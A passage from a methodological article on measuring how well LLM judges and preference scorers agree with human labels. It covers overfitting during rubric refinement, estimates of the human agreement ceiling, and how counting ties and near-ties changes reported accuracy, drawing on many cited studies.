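Overfitting is therefore the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall, but 108 texts are too few to say how much. Running the first and final prompts on the same new texts would show whether the tuning helped DeepSeek at all.

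The choice of judge affected the measured loss of faithfulness on altered facts, which was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi. Kochelka and colleagues chose Kimi as their main judge, partly because of its score on the new texts. Selecting a judge by its score can inflate that score, but the inflation was probably small here because Kimi did not have the highest kappa.

### Better on one measure, worse on another

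A revision can also improve one measure on new data while worsening another. *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial for the open-source evaluation library TruLens, shows this with 72 news summaries that experts had rated for relevance. The tutorial splits the summaries into three sets of 24, with no article appearing in more than one set.

With the original prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored how relevant a summary was to its article, with little further guidance. Its scores on the refinement set were too high. It put 13 of the 24 summaries in the top fifth of the scale, while the experts put only seven there. One summary repeated details about a youth football group and received 0.8 from the model, compared with 0.17 from the experts.

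The author responded by splitting the score into up to six points for the central event, three for supporting context and one for staying focused. The first rubric looked better on the refinement set, but on the validation set it improved calibration and worsened several agreement measures, so the author rejected it. The author then froze the next version and ran it on the test set alongside the original.

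On the 24 test summaries, the new rubric cut the average absolute error from 0.127 to 0.103 and slightly improved the ranking of summaries. But when the scores were converted to relevant-or-not decisions at a threshold of 0.5, kappa fell from 0.830 to 0.655. With either rubric, the judge accepted all 13 relevant summaries, but it wrongly accepted four of the other 11 with the new rubric, up from two with the original. The fall in kappa therefore comes from just two summaries and is weak evidence of how the rubric would do on a larger set.

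The gain in absolute error is uncertain too. The original judge's average error was 0.174 on the refinement set and 0.127 on the test set, although the judge had not changed. That difference of 0.047 is about twice the new rubric's gain of 0.024. Comparing the original judge's refinement score with the new rubric's test score would have shown an improvement of 0.071, most of it due to the choice of summaries. TruLens avoids this mistake by running both judges on the same test set.

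After the bias edits by Huang and colleagues, most measures improved, but richly formatted responses won more often. Adding filler to one of two equally good responses changed the verdict in 9% of cases before the edits and 3% afterwards. The rate fell from 20% to 17% for adding fake citations and from 8% to 4% for rewriting a response from a male-only perspective. In all three tests, the altered response also won less often after the edits.

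Huang and colleagues gave a coding agent eight programs and a written description of each bias, then tested the edited programs on examples from existing bias benchmarks. No specific errors prompted the edits, so the test avoids the usual problem of rescoring the cases that inspired a revision.

But the descriptions included details of the tests, such as an answer reformatted with headers, bullet points and emojis. The results show that the edited programs resist several of the tricks described to the agent, but not whether they would resist others.

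Huang and colleagues also do not report how often the edited programs agree with preference labels. Some people do prefer a well-organised list, so removing a bonus for lists could reduce both bias on the benchmark and agreement with people. To rule this out, the builder would have to score the old and new programs on held-out preference pairs as well as the bias tests.

### Criteria that carried over

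Other studies give more encouraging results. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the language model Qwen3-32B learned a rubric from just 70 preference pairs.

In the method's first step, Qwen takes one pair of responses at a time, writes criteria that explain why people preferred one, and then judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. This is the most extreme form of the refinement loop, since each set of criteria only has to work on a single pair.

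The researchers then discarded most of the criteria produced in the first step. They represented each criterion as a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings lay close together. They selected criteria one at a time, always choosing the one that added the most variety to the set, and stopped when new ones mostly repeated those already chosen. This left about 60 criteria, which they grouped under five headings, including factual accuracy and clear presentation.

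The criteria from the first step reached 95.8% accuracy on the pairs that inspired them. This is in-sample agreement, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new pairs. Each of the five headings in the final rubric, used alone, was right on 59% to 68% of the held-out pairs where it favoured one response. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a rubric can score much higher on its own pairs than its parts do on new ones.

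Used together, the five headings did improve the judge on separate benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B:

| Benchmark | No rubric | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.96% | 93.80% |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.55% | 82.27% |
| RM-Bench | 85.67% | 88.11% |
| JudgeBench | 75.71% | 80.86% |

Xie and colleagues repeated the process five times with different pairs, and the results on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points, so the gains do not depend on a lucky choice of pairs.

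Only part of this improvement came from refinement. Xie and colleagues also tested rubrics that Qwen wrote in one pass, without checking or revising them. These reached 79.84% on RewardBench 2, so about 4.3 of the 6.7 points gained there needed no refinement. On RM-Bench, the unrefined rubrics reached only 86.07%, so refinement accounted for most of the gain. These results are good evidence that revising criteria against labels can help on new data.

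There are two reasons for caution. Xie and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B to write the rubrics after comparing three models on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so the results on those two benchmarks are not fully independent tests. The learned rubric should also be compared with hand-written prompts, which used none of the 70 pairs. One such prompt, adapted from the Arena-Hard benchmark, scored 83.22% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the learned rubric. On JudgeBench, though, it scored only 71.43%, worse than having no rubric.

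*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach to find principles that could explain a set of preferences. A language model proposes principles for individual pairs, merges similar ones and tests each on all the training pairs. It discards those that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and gives the best of the rest to an LLM judge.

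Findeis and colleagues tested their method on human preferences between chatbot answers, using 65 pairs for training and 65 unseen pairs for testing, and repeated the experiment six times. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. They had expected this result because GPT-4o's training had probably taught it similar preferences already.

A further experiment reversed all the labels, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on unseen pairs without principles, and with 66% when given principles learned from the reversed training pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, agreement was 34% without principles and 61% with them.

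Findeis and colleagues show that a judge can learn unfamiliar preferences from a few dozen pairs and apply them to new pairs. The learning was incomplete, since reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have given about 73% agreement in the smaller experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even when given principles that GPT-4o had written.

Huang and colleagues took whole programs written for each of five preference datasets and ran them on the other four. On average, the transferred programs were 1.6 points less accurate than programs written for the target dataset. The difference was within 2 points in 15 of the 20 combinations, and the largest loss was 6.9 points.

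The code therefore transferred well, but before each test Huang and colleagues used labelled pairs from the target dataset to reset each program's threshold and choose which programs to keep. A fixed scorer moved to a new dataset without any labels might lose more of its agreement with people.

They also found that accuracy hardly changed when they used only 5% of the validation pairs, as few as 25 for most datasets, to set each program's weight. But that step relies mainly on how often the programs agree with each other, and they had already used the full validation set to choose the programs. The result therefore doesn't show that 25 labelled pairs are enough to build a scorer.

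*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system, an automatic prompt optimiser in which a language model reads a prompt's successes and failures on training examples and suggests changes. Changes are kept or dropped based on their scores on a separate validation set, which the model never sees. The paper reports its final results on a third set, which avoids the inflation that comes from choosing the prompt with the highest validation score. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points when written critiques were added to a method that generates several prompts and keeps the best. The benchmarks include arithmetic and science questions with definite answers, so their labels are much less noisy than preferences.

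### What helped a revision transfer

The revisions that transferred usually gave the scorer information it lacked. Findeis and colleagues had reversed the labels, which GPT-4o could not detect until it saw some of them. The official grading guidelines in the search experiments did not specify exactly how assessors separated one grade from the next, and the labelled passages helped to show this.

In the experiments by Agichtein and colleagues, the first four labelled passages, one for each grade, produced more than half the gain from all 16. Going from 12 labels to 16 added at most 0.024 to alpha. When Claude then reread its errors on the same 16 passages, it learned little more about how the assessors separated the grades, and most of its remaining errors were probably specific to those passages.

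The labels also had to cover the distinctions that the scorer needed to make. Giving Claude the three passages that best matched the query's keywords, instead of a selection from every grade, changed alpha by no more than 0.031. In another experiment, Claude received 64 labels per query, but on average fewer than five were for relevant passages. This sample led Claude to underestimate how common relevant passages were, so its programs marked about a quarter of new passages as relevant, when the assessors had marked half. The programs' alpha was between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.50 for programs written without any labels for the query.

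Broad criteria seem to transfer better than narrow ones. Findeis and colleagues removed principles that rarely applied, and Xie and colleagues removed criteria that repeated others. When Xie and colleagues picked criteria at random instead of for variety, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 82.27% to 79.11%. This supports filtering but does not show that a rule will transfer just because it is general. Claude wrote yearly guidelines from 10 labelled queries that were meant to apply to every query, and these guidelines made grading worse.

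A general rule can fail when new data differ from the data used to choose it. Agichtein and colleagues decided to round the average of the three programs' grades down, because individual programs had graded too generously on the development and pilot collections. On those collections, rounding down raised alpha by 0.003 to 0.017 compared with rounding to the nearest grade. But on the COVID-19 abstracts, individual programs graded too harshly, and rounding down made this worse. Alpha was 0.508, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would have given 0.576. Choosing between two simple rounding rules leaves almost no room to memorise individual passages, so this loss came from a change in the data and not from overfitting in the usual sense.

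None of these studies varied the novelty, breadth and similarity of the data separately, so it is hard to say which matters most. The comparison using 16 labelled passages comes closest to a controlled one, since the queries, labels and model stayed the same. In that comparison, showing Claude the labels before it wrote the programs helped far more than having it correct its errors on those passages afterwards. Someone who has already refined a scorer on one set of pairs will therefore probably gain more from labelling new kinds of pairs than from another round on the old ones.

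## Estimating how much agreement is possible

Whether the library's 82.5% is believable depends partly on how often people agree with one another. People use the term "human ceiling" for several different measures of this agreement, which can differ by more than ten points on the same data.

### Three figures called the ceiling

Suppose a share p of people prefers the first response in a pair. Two people chosen at random both pick the first response with probability p² and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)², so

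agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

A scorer can do better than this by picking the more popular response every time. It then matches a random person's label with probability

best possible agreement = max(p, 1 − p)

No set of rules can beat this on average, unless the scorer has information about who gave the label.

Researchers also measure how often one person agrees with the majority of a panel, which depends on the panel's size. A panel of one is just another person, while a very large panel almost always picks the more popular response. The agreement rate therefore lies between two-person agreement and the best possible agreement.

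In the invented example, 140 pairs are clear, with 90% of people on one side, and 60 are near-ties:

| | Clear pairs | Near-ties | All 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 82% | 50% | 72.4% |
| One person agrees with the majority of five others | 89.3% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Best scorer matches one person's label | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Best scorer matches the majority of five people | 99.1% | 50% | 84.4% |

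Two people agree with each other less often than the best possible scorer agrees with either of them, because each person sometimes holds the minority view. If m is the share of people who prefer the more popular response, the difference is (1 − m)(2m − 1). It is largest when m is 75%, where it reaches 12.5 percentage points.

A scorer can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if it hasn't overfitted. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites 2022 simulations by Richie and colleagues that led to the same conclusion.

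The figure in the last row of the table is higher because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual labels. Inoshita gives separate ceilings for scoring against one random person and against a majority vote. A builder who tested on majority labels but used the 78% ceiling would wrongly suspect a valid score above it.

### Is 82.5% too high?

The refinement set has one person's label per pair, so its ceiling is 78%. That is an average over possible labels, and a lucky set of labels could take a scorer above it. For a scorer that always picks the better response, and that nobody has fitted to these labels, the number of matches has a standard error of

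√(140 × 0.09 + 60 × 0.25) ≈ 5.25 pairs

or 2.6 percentage points. The library's 82.5% is 4.5 points above the ceiling, which is 1.7 standard errors. Luck alone would take the best possible scorer that high about one time in 20. This is a good reason to suspect that the revisions fitted noise, but it does not prove it.

A score below the ceiling proves even less. If the builder had stopped at 75%, the library would have passed this check even if most of its 10-point gain had come from rules that each fit only one pair.

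The builder also doesn't know that the ceiling is 78%, because one label per pair shows nothing about disagreement. Asking a second person to label every pair would give an estimate of two-person agreement. If that rate is A, the best possible agreement lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. The upper limit applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. With A at 72.4%, the range is 72.4% to 83.5%, so two labels per pair would not be enough to rule out 82.5%.

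### Five designers and a ceiling that was too high

More labels per pair help, but they are easy to misuse. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences between designs, such as posters and logos, that four image generators had made from the same brief. Two groups of five professional designers judged them on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 briefs with six pairs per brief, for 4,320 pairs in all. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

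Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. For each pair they divided the number of votes on the larger side by five, which gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

This formula includes each designer's own vote in the majority. That makes no difference on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs, but it matters a lot on 3–2 pairs. Excluding a majority voter leaves the other four designers tied 2–2, while excluding a minority voter leaves the other four 3–1 against that designer. If a tie counts as half a match, the average agreement on a 3–2 pair is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

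| Vote | Share of pairs | Agreement with own vote included | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

The error is clear if five people choose by flipping coins. They would split 5–0 on 6% of pairs, 4–1 on 31% and 3–2 on 63%. The formula that includes their own votes would give a ceiling of 69%, while comparing each person with the other four gives the correct figure, 50%.

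The correction makes the dataset's best model look better. Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the designers' choices, and it matched the majority on 61.1% of validation pairs. They describe this as about 13 points below a single rater, but the corrected figure for a single rater is 60.2%, so the network seems slightly better than a designer.

That comparison is a little unfair to the designers, because the network was scored against the majority of all five, while each designer was scored against the majority of only the other four. Based on its accuracy on each kind of split, the network would score about 58% against groups of four, again counting ties as half, which puts it roughly 2 points behind a designer. The true gap may be wider, since the network's 61.1% was the highest score among several versions that Zhu and colleagues compared on the same validation pairs.

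They also give another ceiling, 76.7%. It assumes a scorer that is always right on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs and guesses on 3–2 pairs:

0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.466 = 0.767

This is a useful reference point but not an upper limit. A 3–2 vote can come from a population in which 70% of designers prefer one image, and a scorer that always picks the image most designers prefer would be right on 70% of such pairs. The assumption about the other pairs is too generous, because five people with no shared preference still split 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5% of pairs.

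The votes don't settle where the real limit is. Here are two invented populations that would produce votes much like the real ones:

| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | Best possible agreement with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the dataset | 17% | 36% | 47% | unknown |
| 70% prefer one image in every pair | 17% | 39% | 44% | 84% |
| Even split on half the pairs, 78% prefer one image on the rest | 18% | 36% | 46% | 71% |

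Zhu and colleagues warn that any accuracy above 78% on this dataset is suspect and probably comes from leaked validation data. The warning is sensible if the designers resemble the population in the last row, but if they are closer to the population in the row above, a scorer could exceed 78% without leaked data.

In either case, the network has a lot of room to improve. On pairs where all five designers agreed, it was right only 65.3% of the time, while a scorer that always picked the more popular image would be right more than 90% of the time in both invented populations. A scorer can be nearly as good as one designer and still be far below the highest possible agreement, because one designer's choices don't reliably predict the others'.

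### Splitting the raters into two groups

The 74.1% figure is circular, since the same votes define the majority and measure agreement with it. Inoshita addresses this by dividing each item's labellers into two groups. The first group's labels are used to estimate the ceiling, and the second group's are used to test both the model and an "oracle" that always gives the first group's most likely label. If the oracle's accuracy on the second group is close to the estimated ceiling, that supports the estimate. If it is much lower, the estimate fitted noise in the first group's labels.

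The majority vote of three designers correctly predicts the choice of one of the other two 60.2% of the time, averaged over all the ways of choosing the three. Because this prediction doesn't use the votes it is tested on, the best possible agreement with one designer must be at least about 60%. Two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, which gives an upper limit of 69.5% under the square-root formula. So apart from sampling error, the ceiling for predicting one designer is between 60% and 70%.

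Splitting the raters removes the circularity but leaves fewer labels for estimating the ceiling. Inoshita found that this estimate can be very unstable. The main test used GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral, with an average of 3.4 raters per text. Inoshita grouped the emotions into broader categories and asked what share of a public classifier's errors no classifier could have avoided.

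The classifier reached between 38% and 103% of the estimated ceiling, depending on how Inoshita estimated it. At 38%, most of the classifier's errors are avoidable and a better model would help. At 100%, the classifier is already as good as it can be. No classifier can exceed the true ceiling, so Inoshita treats a figure above 100% as a sign of a problem. It could mean that the estimated ceiling is too low, that the classifier has seen the test labels, or that the ceiling and the score refer to different kinds of label.

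The estimates vary because three labels give little information about how a whole population would answer. Treating the observed shares as the population's shares makes people look more unanimous than they are. For example, when three people choose between two options by flipping coins, the larger side gets 75% of the votes on average. Statistical corrections for this raise the estimate of unavoidable error, but they rely on assumptions about how opinions vary from text to text. Some of the disagreement comes from careless labelling, and when Inoshita adjusted for an estimate of those mistakes, the simplest estimate of unavoidable error fell.

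The only claim that held up under every method was that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Similarly, when each pair has only a few labels, it is more honest to report a range of plausible ceilings on a preference scorer's agreement with people than a single figure.

### Comparing the scorer with one person

A builder may not need to know the ceiling at all. If the alternative to using the scorer is to hire another rater, it is enough to know whether the scorer would be as good as that rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items. For preference pairs it works like this:

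1. Leave out one person. For each pair, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the scorer and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the scorer does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the scorer. A draw counts for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. Then test whether the scorer's rate is significantly higher than what is left.
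4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The scorer and the person are measured against the same target, which includes neither the scorer's choices nor the person's. This avoids the mistake behind the 74.1% figure. It also means the scorer can do better than a person, whereas Calderon and colleagues object that the usual agreement measures treat human performance as the limit.

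They tried six language models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets, which covered text and images. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one kind of prompt. That is encouraging, but trying several combinations makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Their correction accounts for the comparisons with different people but not for the choice among models and prompts, so a builder who picks the winner this way should run the test again on new items.

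When people disagree a lot, the builder should check how far above chance they agree with each other before choosing a margin. With two options per pair and ties counted as half, the difference between the two rates in step 2 equals the difference in agreement with the remaining people. For the designers, that difference is about 2 points between a designer and the trained network, and about 10 points between a designer and a coin flip. With a margin much above 10 points and enough pairs, random guessing could pass the test on this dataset.

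A fair comparison with human raters also requires testing the refined scorer on pairs its builder has not read, because the raters were never corrected to match the labels in the refinement set.

### What 92 pairs can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how well language models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It is unrelated to the design dataset of the same name. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would be right on 77%.

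They recruited ten safety researchers and assigned four to each set of three proposals. The researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements two at a time, and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and gave them scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

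The human figure estimates how often people agree with each other, so a model could legitimately exceed it. The figure is also partly simulated, because in 74 of the 92 pairs the two proposals answered different prompts, and often no other researcher had rated both. For these pairs, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked whether the difference in scores matched the label. They excluded seven pairs because the scores tied. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they removed to meet the limit of ten. If the labeller and the other researchers were equally reliable, 77% agreement between them would be consistent with a best possible agreement of up to 87%.

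The 77% also applies only to pairs that passed the filters. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs from the same prompt, which is hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences, and to 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, although few pairs remained. Excluding close pairs usually raises the ceiling. Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to check the effect of their filters and to produce the 77%, so the estimate may be slightly too high.

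Some of the disagreement might disappear if people had more time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. That matches the schedule in the paper, which allowed 90 minutes for rating 15 proposals and another 60 for discussing them.

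Even if the human figure were firm, 92 pairs would give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. A score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two figures as independent, so there probably is a gap, but its size is very uncertain.

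It is less clear that Fable 5 does better than guessing. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. If 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect their scores to range from about 40% to 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it rated one proposal at a time. These increases are some evidence of real ability, though both versions used the same labels.

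On 92 pairs, a single model would have to score above about 60% or below about 40% for guessing to be an unlikely explanation. Narrowing the interval around a 60% score to 5 points either way would take about 370 independent pairs.

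## Deciding how to count ties and near-ties

The refined library matched 136 of the 200 labels on new pairs, or 68%. Suppose the builder uses these pairs as a test set and that, like the refinement set, they include 140 clear pairs and 60 near-ties. If the library does no better than a coin flip on the near-ties, it matched 30 of those labels and 106 of the labels on clear pairs. Its agreement is 68% if near-ties count the same as clear pairs, but about 76% if they are left out.

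### One scorer, five figures

To treat near-ties separately, the builder first has to find them, for example by asking several people to judge each pair. Dropping them raises agreement to 75.7%, or 106 matches on 140 pairs. Relabelling them as ties lowers it to 53%, because the library never outputs a tie and so gets all 60 wrong.

The builder could also have the library output a tie when two scores are close. Suppose it outputs 40 ties, 24 on near-ties and 16 on clear pairs, and matches the label on 98 of the other 124 clear pairs. It is then correct on 98 + 24 = 122 of the 200 pairs, or 61%.

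| Rule | Correct | Pairs counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a winner and the library always picks one | 136 | 200 | 68% |
| Drop the near-ties | 106 | 140 | 75.7% |
| Label near-ties as ties, but the library never calls a tie | 106 | 200 | 53% |
| Label near-ties as ties, and the library calls 40 ties | 122 | 200 | 61% |
| The same, but drop every pair that either side calls a tie | 98 | 124 | 79% |

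Each response has the same library score in all five rows. The highest and lowest figures are 26 points apart, which is more than the 14.5 points of optimism from refining the library.

### Near-ties take up much of the builder's effort

Near-ties make up 30% of the test pairs but 47% of the library's errors (30 of 64). A builder who revises a scorer by reading errors like these spends almost half their effort on labels that another person would reverse half the time.

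This share grows as the scorer improves. For a scorer at the 78% ceiling, near-ties would make up 30 of the 44 remaining disagreements, or 68%, and none of the 44 would be a real mistake.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs also provide little evidence about how well a judge ranks texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength. If Δ is the first text's strength minus the second's, people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of Δ, so the size of Δ measures how much evidence the verdict provides about the ranking. It is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 when 90% of people prefer one text, about 0.4 when 60% do, and zero when people split evenly, but an agreement rate weights all three pairs equally.

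Brocai and Becker simulated judges that each matched human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors fell mostly on pairs where the two texts differed greatly in quality ranked the texts much less accurately than the others.

They also had six language models compare school reading passages and student essays, showing each pair in both orders. The more often a model kept the same verdict in both orders on the most unequal quarter of pairs, the closer its ranking tended to be to the human one (a correlation of 0.90). For the closest quarter of pairs, the correlation was only 0.25. Both correlations are based on only 12 points (six models on two sets of texts), and they concern a judge's consistency rather than its agreement with people.

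### Tie calibration

If people can rate two outputs as tied, a scorer needs a way to do the same. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studies this problem in machine translation, where expert translators mark the errors in each translation and two translations with equal error scores tie. In its English–German data, 53% of pairs were ties, but many automatic metrics give decimal scores and almost never tie.

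Their measure, pairwise accuracy, gives credit for predicting ties:

accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_people + T_scorer + T_both)

C is the number of pairs that people and the scorer put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The three T terms count the pairs that only people tie, that only the scorer ties, and that both tie. For the library with 40 ties, the formula gives (98 + 24)/(98 + 26 + 36 + 16 + 24) = 61%.

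Tie calibration then chooses a threshold, ε, below which a difference in scores counts as a tie:

1. Calculate the difference between the two scores in every labelled pair.
2. Treat each of these differences as a candidate for ε.
3. For each candidate, call a tie on every pair whose difference is no larger than ε, and keep the scorer's choice on the rest.
4. Calculate pairwise accuracy for each candidate and keep the ε with the highest.

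Here are six invented pairs:

| Score difference | Human label | Scorer's choice before calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | tie | wrong |
| 0.05 | one response better | right |
| 0.08 | tie | wrong |
| 0.12 | tie | wrong |
| 0.30 | one response better | right |
| 0.45 | one response better | wrong |

Without a threshold, the scorer is right on two of the six pairs. With ε = 0.12, it gets the three ties right but now gets the second pair wrong, so it is right on four, the most any threshold achieves.

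A high tie rate can make calibrated accuracy look more impressive than it is. On the English–German data, the best metric reached 60.5%, but a dummy metric that labels every pair a tie reached 53.4%. Any scorer can match the dummy if ε is large enough, so a builder should also report the dummy's accuracy on the same pairs.

In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) faced the same problem when setting their thresholds. On one of their tasks, people gave every answer the same rating. A threshold fitted to that task alone could have scored 100% by making everything a tie, so they fitted one threshold, ε, per metric on all the tasks together.

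The builder should fit ε on the validation set and freeze it with the rest of the scorer. Fitting it on the test set inflates the result, because it keeps the best of many versions. The inflation is probably small, since ε is a single number and nearby values change few verdicts. It matters more that the best ε depends on how common ties are in the data used to fit it. Deutsch and colleagues tested whether one metric's ε transferred between data from 2021 and 2022. For English–German, accuracy changed by only about 2% of its value. For Chinese–English, ε did not transfer well, probably because people had tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

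For their main results, they nevertheless fitted ε on the test data. They argue that this allows a fair comparison between metrics, which is reasonable when the goal is to find the better metric and all are treated the same way. But a builder wants to know how often the scorer will agree with people on new pairs, which come without labels for fitting ε.

Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of each difference. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, built artificial metrics that each detected one kind of translation error perfectly. A good measure should give higher scores to the metrics that detect the errors people consider more serious. The scores from pairwise accuracy had a correlation of only 0.30 with the seriousness of the error, compared with 0.74 for their alternative, which correlates the size of the scorer's differences with the size of the human ones.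 The alternative is more sensitive to a single extreme score, and using it on preference pairs would require people to say how strongly they prefer a response.

### How MT-Bench's figures changed without ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. They calculated agreement with ties as a third option, and again using only the votes where neither side called a tie:

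| | With ties | Without ties | Share of votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two people, first turn | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% | 85% | 65% |
| Two people, second turn | 67% | 82% | 67% |

Dropping ties raised measured agreement by 15 to 19 percentage points. Some of this increase comes from chance, since random guessing matches 33% of the time with three options and 50% with two. After correcting for chance as kappa does, agreement between GPT-4 and a person still rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

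The paper highlights that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%). With ties included, the second-turn figures were 66% and 67%. Agreement between people was measured on only about 700 votes, so that one-point gap is not a real difference.

Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. On votes from the Arena website, the results were:

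| Judge | Agreement with people, with ties | Without ties | Share of votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

When ties are excluded, GPT-4's lead over Claude in agreement with people shrinks from 11 points to 3. Claude's figure without ties leaves out more than half the votes, including all those on pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict.

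More recent judges show the same pattern. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared pairs of search results whose relevance grades differed. Every model was right more than 85% of the time when it chose a result, but the models called ties on 24% to 45% of pairs, or slightly more.

A judge can also call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. It matched clear human preferences 2,298 times and reversed them 1,102 times. A method based on the facts in each response matched 1,862 and reversed 817. If we count only the pairs where both people and the method picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 68% of the time and the fact-based method 70%. These percentages don't show that GPT-4.1 made about 720 more decisions and got roughly 60% of the extra ones right.

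### When the scorer decides which pairs count

The effect is easiest to see when a scorer's own confidence determines which pairs are counted. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system in which a language model writes a rubric, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. They compared the rubrics with human preferences using "selective preference accuracy", which counts only pairs whose rubric scores differ by more than 0.10 out of a maximum of 1. They chose this margin because smaller differences may come from random variation in the model that applies the rubric.

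The test used 1,147 human-labelled pairs, chosen to be difficult. Each pair was scored three times, for 3,441 comparisons. The last column below adds the dropped comparisons back and counts each as half a match, as if the scorer had flipped a coin:

| Method | Selective accuracy | Share kept | Accuracy with dropped comparisons as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 59.8% | 51% | 55.0% |
| Coding agent that designs its own procedure | 59.3% | 46% | 54.3% |
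| RRD, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones | 58.7% | 56% | 54.9% |
| OpenRubrics, a model trained to write rubrics | 57.5% | 62% | 54.6% |

Rubricon's lead of 0.5 points over the coding agent is much smaller than the standard error of 1.9 points on each figure. In the last column, the agent drops from second place to fourth. That column is only a rough correction, since the true accuracy on the dropped comparisons may be above 50%, but selective accuracy means little without the share of pairs kept.

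A fixed margin also treats short and long rubrics differently. The rubrics in OpenRubrics have about seven criteria each, so with equal weights one criterion would move the score by 0.14, enough to pass the margin. With 20 criteria, it would take three criteria to pass. Each method is therefore tested on a different set of pairs, partly because of its rubric length.

To avoid this, Tkachenko and colleagues could have reported accuracy on all pairs alongside the selective figure, or accuracy on the pairs that every method kept. Selective accuracy is still useful if the scorer will pass its close calls to a person, because it estimates how reliable the scorer's remaining decisions are. The share of pairs kept then shows how much work is left for people.

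### Does a stronger preference predict agreement?

A builder could instead identify near-ties by asking people how strongly they prefer their choice. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gives a strength from 1 to 3.

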